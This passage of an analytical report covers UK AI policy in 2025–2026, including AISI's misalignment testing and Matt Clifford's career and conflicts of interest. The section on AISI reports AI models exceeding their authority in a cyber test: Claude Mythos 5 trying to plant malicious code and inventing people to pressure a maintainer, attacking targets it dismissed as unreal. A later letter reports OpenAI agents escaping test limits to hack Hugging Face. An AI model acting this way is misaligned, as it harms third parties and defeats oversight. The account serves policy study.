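Heidy Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, made a different criticism. She saw AISI's partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military uses of frontier AI. She argued that these models have security weaknesses of their own, and that an adversary may be able to extract sensitive data used to train them. She welcomed the possibility that AISI would investigate such risks, but feared that superficial checks, carried out in the name of security, would clear the models for use before they were ready. She wanted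 independent evaluation, insulated from partnerships with industry.

Khlaaf read more into the defence partnership than Kyle had announced, since he had described it as a way to assess what frontier models could do, not as a plan to deploy them. Her point about independence is stronger, because AISI relied on companies' consent for access to their models and the government had just announced a partnership with one of those companies.

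Kyle did not answer her directly. He gave his fullest defence in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Kyle (2025) told Onwurah that the new name matched what the public expected of such a body, and that DSIT was dealing with bias elsewhere. He cited the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which helps develop remedies for discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance.

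That reply is only partly convincing. Neither programme, as he described it, would test the most powerful models for bias, and AISI had the access and the staff to do so. He was right that scientists should not settle political arguments about fairness. But researchers can measure whether a model gives worse advice to working-class people, and had already done so for the guests at Bletchley.

### What AISI did next

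AISI's publications are a better guide than its name to whether it kept working on loss of control. In November 2025 it published *Investigating models for misalignment*, on its tests of three Claude models, one of them not yet released. The tests measured whether a model would misbehave when it had the chance, whereas most safety tests measure what a model can do. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) set out the institute's methods for such tests the following April. By then AISI had also announced funding for 60 outside projects on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

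In July 2026 the problem occurred in one of AISI's own experiments. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how staff set seven models a hacking challenge on a simulated network, in 122 runs. They left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to see the most the models could do. In ten runs, a model took action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

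AISI accepted some blame. It had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran, and it had misconfigured some tasks so that they appeared impossible to solve within the rules. But the models also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI concluded that harm could come from capable systems exceeding their authority as well as from people misusing them. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs.

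AISI then studied the models' part in the failure, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Its researchers recreated the test in simulation and questioned the model about what it was allowed to do. The technical report on this work, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), found that Mythos 5 often decided on poor grounds that its targets were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most marked in Mythos 5. The researchers advised testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to believe it is in a simulation.

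AISI clearly continued to work on loss of control, although these publications do not show how it divided its money between that and misuse. They also count against Khlaaf's fear of easy approval, since AISI publicly exposed serious misconduct by a model from one of the government's partners. Her worry about dependence on industry has more support. In September 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that Anthropic had released its next Mythos model without giving it to AISI for testing, the first time the company had bypassed the institute.

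### The law that did not arrive

Labour's promises to legislate on the most powerful models and to put AISI on a statutory footing still stood in January 2025. But Starmer said in his speech that Britain would "test and understand AI before we regulate it". That was consistent with the promises, but it gave ministers a reason to wait, because there would always be new models to understand. After the Paris summit, the law firm Pinsent Masons still listed statutory guardrails among the government's pledges. Kyle mentioned neither legislation nor a statutory footing in his February statement or his letter to Onwurah, although both documents were about AISI.

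The government's later announcements follow the same pattern. In the January 2026 progress report, ministers described funding for AISI, independent checks on AI products and supervised trials, but no bill on frontier models. In November 2026 they promised to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services and data centres. They asked the AI companies for openness and offered AISI's help with testing. Ministers did not say in any of these documents that they had abandoned the frontier bill, so "unfulfilled" is a safer description of the promise than "broken". Clifford had asked them to clarify quickly how they would regulate frontier models. Judging by these announcements, they still had not done so almost two years later.

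### Policy by December 2026

By its own count, the UK government had met 38 of the Action Plan's 50 commitments by January 2026. It had named five AI Growth Zones and given AISI £240 million, and the institute had tested 30 frontier models. Andy Burnham, who had replaced Starmer as Prime Minister by July, then created an AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, the former chief scientific adviser, to pursue growth and better public services. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), responsibility for AISI would move from DSIT to the Prime Minister's office, where the taskforce also sat. Burnham was thus reuniting the growth and safety work that Sunak had separated in 2023.

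On 30 November 2026 Burnham made loss of control his main message on AI, warning MPs that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, in ways nobody could be sure of controlling. AISI's directors, De Zoete and Burnikell, had briefed him on the growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute thought, without being certain, that AI's abilities could outpace human oversight, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that the institute also saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) set out Burnham's response: a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and £500 million for frontier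 testing, cyber defence and the protection of public services. He also wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027, with human control of AI as its central principle.

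## Whether his priorities changed: commentators' views and his later conduct

Clifford's critics reversed their complaint within months. ITPro's *Who is Matt Clifford?* recounts a 2024 Financial Times report that critics thought an unelected adviser had too much influence over British AI policy and had focused it on safety, meaning extreme, existential dangers rather than more immediate problems such as bias and inaccuracy. In January 2025, Fortune presented his Action Plan as a sign that safety was out of favour.

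Someone who cared mainly about bias might consistently have made both complaints, disliking the Bletchley summit for its focus on the wrong dangers and then the plan for its focus on growth. Both complaints were also based on work that ministers had given Clifford, and that work alone cannot show what he would have chosen to do.

### Political mood or two different jobs

Clifford may simply have moved with the political mood, but this is only a hypothesis, and the best evidence for it is timing. He warned about bioweapons while advising a prime minister who was about to host a safety summit, and talked about productivity while advising one who wanted growth. Fortune (2025) made a similar claim in February, though about the British government rather than Clifford, when it wrote that AISI's revised mission seemed to be part of a strategy of "falling into lockstep" with Donald Trump's.

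The dates do not fit the idea that Clifford was following the political mood in Washington. He took on the review in July 2024, and his term as lead reviewer ended two months before Trump won the presidential election. It is harder to dismiss the idea that he was following the mood in Britain, because Labour ministers wanted a growth plan and he supplied one. But he kept making the case for growth after he left Downing Street, when he no longer had to please ministers.

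By his own account, Clifford has done several jobs with one purpose. His personal website opens with the question "How do we make the AI era go well for the world?" and then describes the summit, the plan and his present job. The best evidence for this account is def/acc, an Entrepreneur First programme he ran without a government commission in 2024, the year he began the plan. It was for founders who wanted their companies to help make a future with powerful AI go well. The name is short for "defensive acceleration", the idea of speeding up technologies that protect people from dangerous ones. Clifford would have had little reason to build a programme around those dangers if he had stopped believing in them.

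Clifford's account doesn't settle whether his priorities changed, because almost anything can count as making AI go well, including testing whether a model can help someone make bioweapons and persuading accountants to use chatbots. He could have kept the same purpose throughout and still come to care much less about one part of it.

### An investor writing policy

Other critics focused on his financial interests. In January 2025, a week after the plan came out, the investigative newsletter Democracy for Sale reported that while writing it he had sat on the advisory board of Hakluyt Capital, a £40 million fund that invests in AI companies (*Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt*). Varun Chandra, Starmer's business adviser, had created the fund and reportedly still had an interest in it. Clifford joined the board in June 2024, a month before Kyle gave him the review, and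 his public register of interests did not mention the role.

DSIT first told the newsletter that Clifford had left the fund, although the fund's website still listed him. Hakluyt Capital then said he had stepped down the previous week, just as the newsletter began asking questions. Clifford replied that the role was unpaid, that he had attended no board meetings and that he had given no advice on any AI company. He thought DSIT's safeguards dealt with any actual or perceived conflict. DSIT said he had declared "all relevant outside interests" to it.

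The headline was a little unfair to him, because Democracy for Sale itself understood that he had told DSIT about the role and that officials had left it off the public register. Ian Blackford, a member of the Committee on Standards in Public Life, called the omission a "failure of government". Sue Hawley of the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption warned that unless such conflicts were managed better, the public might conclude that people with vested interests were directing AI policy.

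In March the newsletter obtained a fuller list through a freedom of information request. According to Democracy for Sale's *Revealed*, Clifford had interests in nearly 500 technology companies, 449 of them through Entrepreneur First, which he co-owned. The number is a poor guide to how much he stood to gain, since Entrepreneur First backs many very young companies and he owned only part of it. But some holdings were substantial. The newsletter had reported in January that Entrepreneur First held about 12% of Accurx on behalf of Clifford and other investors. Accurx had earned at least £27 million in four years by selling messaging and booking software to the National Health Service. Clifford said he had never worked on health policy related to the company's business.

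The newsletter also connected him to the copyright dispute. The Startup Coalition, an industry group that Google helps to fund, had lobbied for the government's proposal to exempt AI developers from parts of copyright law. Entrepreneur First had stakes in at least eight companies involved in the coalition, and its chief operating officer, Tom Shinner, sat on the coalition's board. The coalition met ministers about once a month to discuss AI regulation and copyright. Beeban Kidron, a film-maker and independent member of the House of Lords, called the government's copyright consultation "fixed" in favour of AI firms. A coalition spokesperson said regular contact with ministers was a normal part of representing start-ups. Neither Clifford nor DSIT had replied to the newsletter when it published.

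These facts show that Clifford's firm had a stake in the outcome and close links to a group lobbying for it. In his plan, he had also asked for copyright rules at least as favourable to AI developers as the European Union's. But none of this shows that he wrote the recommendation for the coalition's benefit, and many people in technology who did not have his investments wanted the same thing.

DSIT imposed restrictions on him as the Prime Minister's adviser. The UK government register shows that he agreed to make no new AI investments, to take no part in public procurement decisions, and to stay out of Entrepreneur First's investment decisions until ten weeks after he left. He also agreed to sell his shares in Faculty, an AI company, for no more than they were worth when he signed, and had done so by February 2025. However, these conditions came with the post he took up on the day the plan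 was published. The register lists none for the review, when he was deciding what to recommend.

An unnamed industry source put the general objection most sharply, telling Democracy for Sale that entrepreneurs should be involved but that it was wrong to let a man "who runs the firm with the most AI investments in Europe" write the policy. That is a good argument for giving the job to a panel, or at least for publishing the author's interests first. But it does much less to explain why Clifford talked about catastrophe in 2023 and growth in 2025, because he was an investor in both years. When he gave evidence after Bletchley, the chairman introduced him to MPs as the chief executive of Entrepreneur First.

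His investments explain what stayed the same better than what changed. In both years he wanted to spare small companies new burdens, and he owned stakes in small companies. His 2023 proposals focused scrutiny on a few developers of frontier models, so they placed little burden on the companies in his portfolio. The plan called for government to buy more from start-ups, which offered such companies a new customer. An investor in small firms could support both programmes without changing his mind, but so could someone who sincerely believed that small firms were harmless and useful. The public record does not distinguish between these explanations.

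### What he said after leaving government

Clifford's statements after July 2025 are better evidence of his priorities than the plan, because he was not answering a minister's question when he made them. In September 2025 he again warned that Britain was adopting AI too slowly. In October he gave a speech on how to "Make the UK Rich Again", which has had well over a million views, according to his website.

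He also still took part in discussions of AI catastrophe. In January 2026 he and the former Conservative minister Rory Stewart spoke to Yoshua Bengio for an episode of the podcast The Rest Is Politics. In *Will AI End Humanity?*, Campbell (2026) introduced the episode by asking whether people should keep building AI if there was even a 1% chance that it could destroy them. Clifford's participation shows that he still thought the subject worth discussing, but not how he would answer the question.

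His longest public statement from this period is an April 2026 interview with the broadcaster Amol Rajan, the BBC's *Going for Growth* (2026). Asked what Britain should do now, he said that "the single biggest thing is adoption". Britain relies for growth on life sciences, finance, professional services and the creative industries. He expected AI to transform all of these industries, which also face foreign competition, so the City of London might boom if it adopted the technology quickly and shrink if it did not. He compared AI with steam power, saying that building the railways had mattered much more than inventing the engine.

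He also returned to the question of whether a few companies should have so much power, which he had raised after Bletchley but left out of the plan. Rajan worried that AI would create an aristocracy of owners, and Clifford agreed this was a danger. He did not want "a very small number of private companies" in the United States to determine how AI developed, but he did not want to stop them either. His answer was "AI sovereignty", by which he meant having some successful AI companies in Britain, without trying to be self-sufficient. These would give the country a say in international rules, something to bargain with, and tax revenue to help people who lost out. He said he had felt the lack of bargaining chips when negotiating with two American administrations.

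In a 75-minute interview with Rajan, Clifford did not bring up biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control. Rajan gave him a chance to near the end, observing that AI, unlike earlier technologies, makes its own decisions, and that Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, worried that developers were racing when they should slow down and collaborate. Clifford talked about democracy and the distribution of power, whereas in 2023 he had told MPs that competition would push companies to cut testing short. He warmly praised AISI, but as proof that the state could be quick and capable, saying that it moved as fast as the best start-ups he had backed.

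Some of this silence is natural, because the interview was about Britain's wealth. It is still telling, because he had plenty of time and chose to raise other worries. In a follow-up episode, the BBC's *Is AI Coming for Your Job?*, he answered questions about inequality, creativity and universal basic income, but listeners chose those subjects.

One of Clifford's arguments to Rajan bears on safety, though he did not apply it to safety. He thought Britain gave up possible gains by trying to protect itself from every possible loss. Neighbours who object to new housing are easy to put on television, while the teenager who will grow up without a proper bedroom is a statistic. Clifford used this, persuasively, to explain delays in planning, energy and pension reform. But the victims of a future AI catastrophe are just as invisible as the teenager, and the companies that would bear the cost of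 preventing it are well able to object. Applied consistently, his argument would support spending more on prevention.

He said more about danger in a podcast with Xuyang Zhu in mid-2026. Mondaq's list of its main points includes how AI is changing the balance between cyber attackers and defenders. Cyberattacks were one of the two threats he had named on television in 2023, so he had not dropped misuse altogether, though the podcast treated it as a risk for businesses to plan for. Another point was that open-source models were catching up with the frontier within months. His original policy was to concentrate scrutiny on the few companies building the strongest models, which gives less protection if anyone can soon download a model nearly as good.

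The podcast argued for applying existing law and strengthening bodies such as AISI instead of passing a UK AI Act. This is close to what he told MPs in 2023, when he criticised the European Union's AI Act for applying to even the smallest firms. It is less clear whether he would also oppose a narrow law on frontier models, like the one Labour had promised.

### The move to Anthropic

Clifford told Rajan in April that he was giving up full-time work at Entrepreneur First and wanted to "do something big". His move to Anthropic as managing director of international affairs became public on 2 September 2026. He would lead its dealings with governments outside North America, as part of a policy team of 70, according to The Stack. In his post about the move, he wrote that no single actor should make the decisions that shape AI's impact. He said that people everywhere wanted "real agency" over how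 their societies used the technology, and that Anthropic took that seriously.

These reasons continue the argument about power he had made to Rajan. But in April he had not wanted a few American companies to determine the future of AI, and in September he went to work for one of them. Tom Darling, who runs the British campaign group The New Contract, raised this objection in openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*. He argued that British start-ups would now compete for government contracts against a lobbyist who had gained his contacts as their champion. He blamed the lure of money and a technology industry that, in his view, talked about sovereignty while treating Britain as an American outpost.

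Darling is right about the tension with sovereignty, although Clifford never promised to work only for British firms and had long advised founders to raise money in Silicon Valley. The charge has little to do with safety, since someone might join a company building the most capable models either because they feared catastrophe or because they wanted rapid adoption. Clifford also had not simply adopted his new employer's opinions. In April he had told Rajan that entry-level office jobs would "almost certainly" survive, despite Dario Amodei's warning about them the year before.

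### Leaving ARIA

Clifford at first intended to remain chair of ARIA, the public research agency. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which had questioned him after Bletchley, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called this plan a "clear conflict of interest", because ARIA spends public money on research, much of it involving AI. She asked how the government had assessed the conflict and what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. She also asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough, after OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test in July and hacked the Hugging Face platform. Clifford had defended such commitments to the committee in 2023.

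Anthropic's answer was that Clifford would stand aside from ARIA business involving the company, and that ARIA's executives, not its chair, decided on purchases and on spending within programmes (Figueiredo, 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*). This mattered in practice because ARIA already held a commercial licence with Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Anthropic said that he had no part in discussions about the licence and could not see them.

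The arrangement lasted less than a week. On 7 September Clifford announced that he would step down so that his new role would not become "a distraction" from ARIA's work. According to The Next Web, the Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. But when Darling challenged him online that evening, Clifford said nobody had asked him to resign.

The government's later account makes both versions plausible. The science minister, McDonald (2026), told Onwurah that officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and had agreed safeguards with him in August. He dated Clifford's decision to resign to 6 September, two days after her letter. Officials had cleared the dual role, and a select committee cannot dismiss the chair of an agency, so "forced" is probably too strong. But Clifford had known about the conflict for at least five weeks and had planned to stay. The public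 reaction was what changed between 2 and 6 September, so it very likely led him to resign, even if nobody asked him to.

Jonathan Reynolds, the business and science secretary, asked Clifford to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. McDonald listed stricter rules for those two months: ARIA could agree no partnerships with Anthropic, Clifford had to stand aside from decisions that might disproportionately benefit the company, and the agency had to report to the ministry every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. A second committee chair, Liam Byrne, asked in the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026) whether officials had considered how the dual role would look to the public, and whether they would publish their assessments.

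Nobody has alleged that Clifford misused his position. The Next Web reports a more general worry from Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy. He argued that when someone takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a private company soon after leaving government, the state may be in a weaker position when it later wants to urge caution. This part of the conflict-of-interest dispute concerns safety most, because Clifford knew how the government had negotiated access to frontier models and now represented one of the companies it had negotiated with.

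A disagreement of that kind was already under way over Anthropic's decision to bypass AISI, which *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September. Clifford had been at Anthropic for about a week and probably had no part in the decision. But government testing before release was the main policy he had taken from Bletchley into the Action Plan, and relations with the British government are now part of his job. Whether he presses Anthropic to return to AISI will be a better guide to his priorities than his choice of employer.
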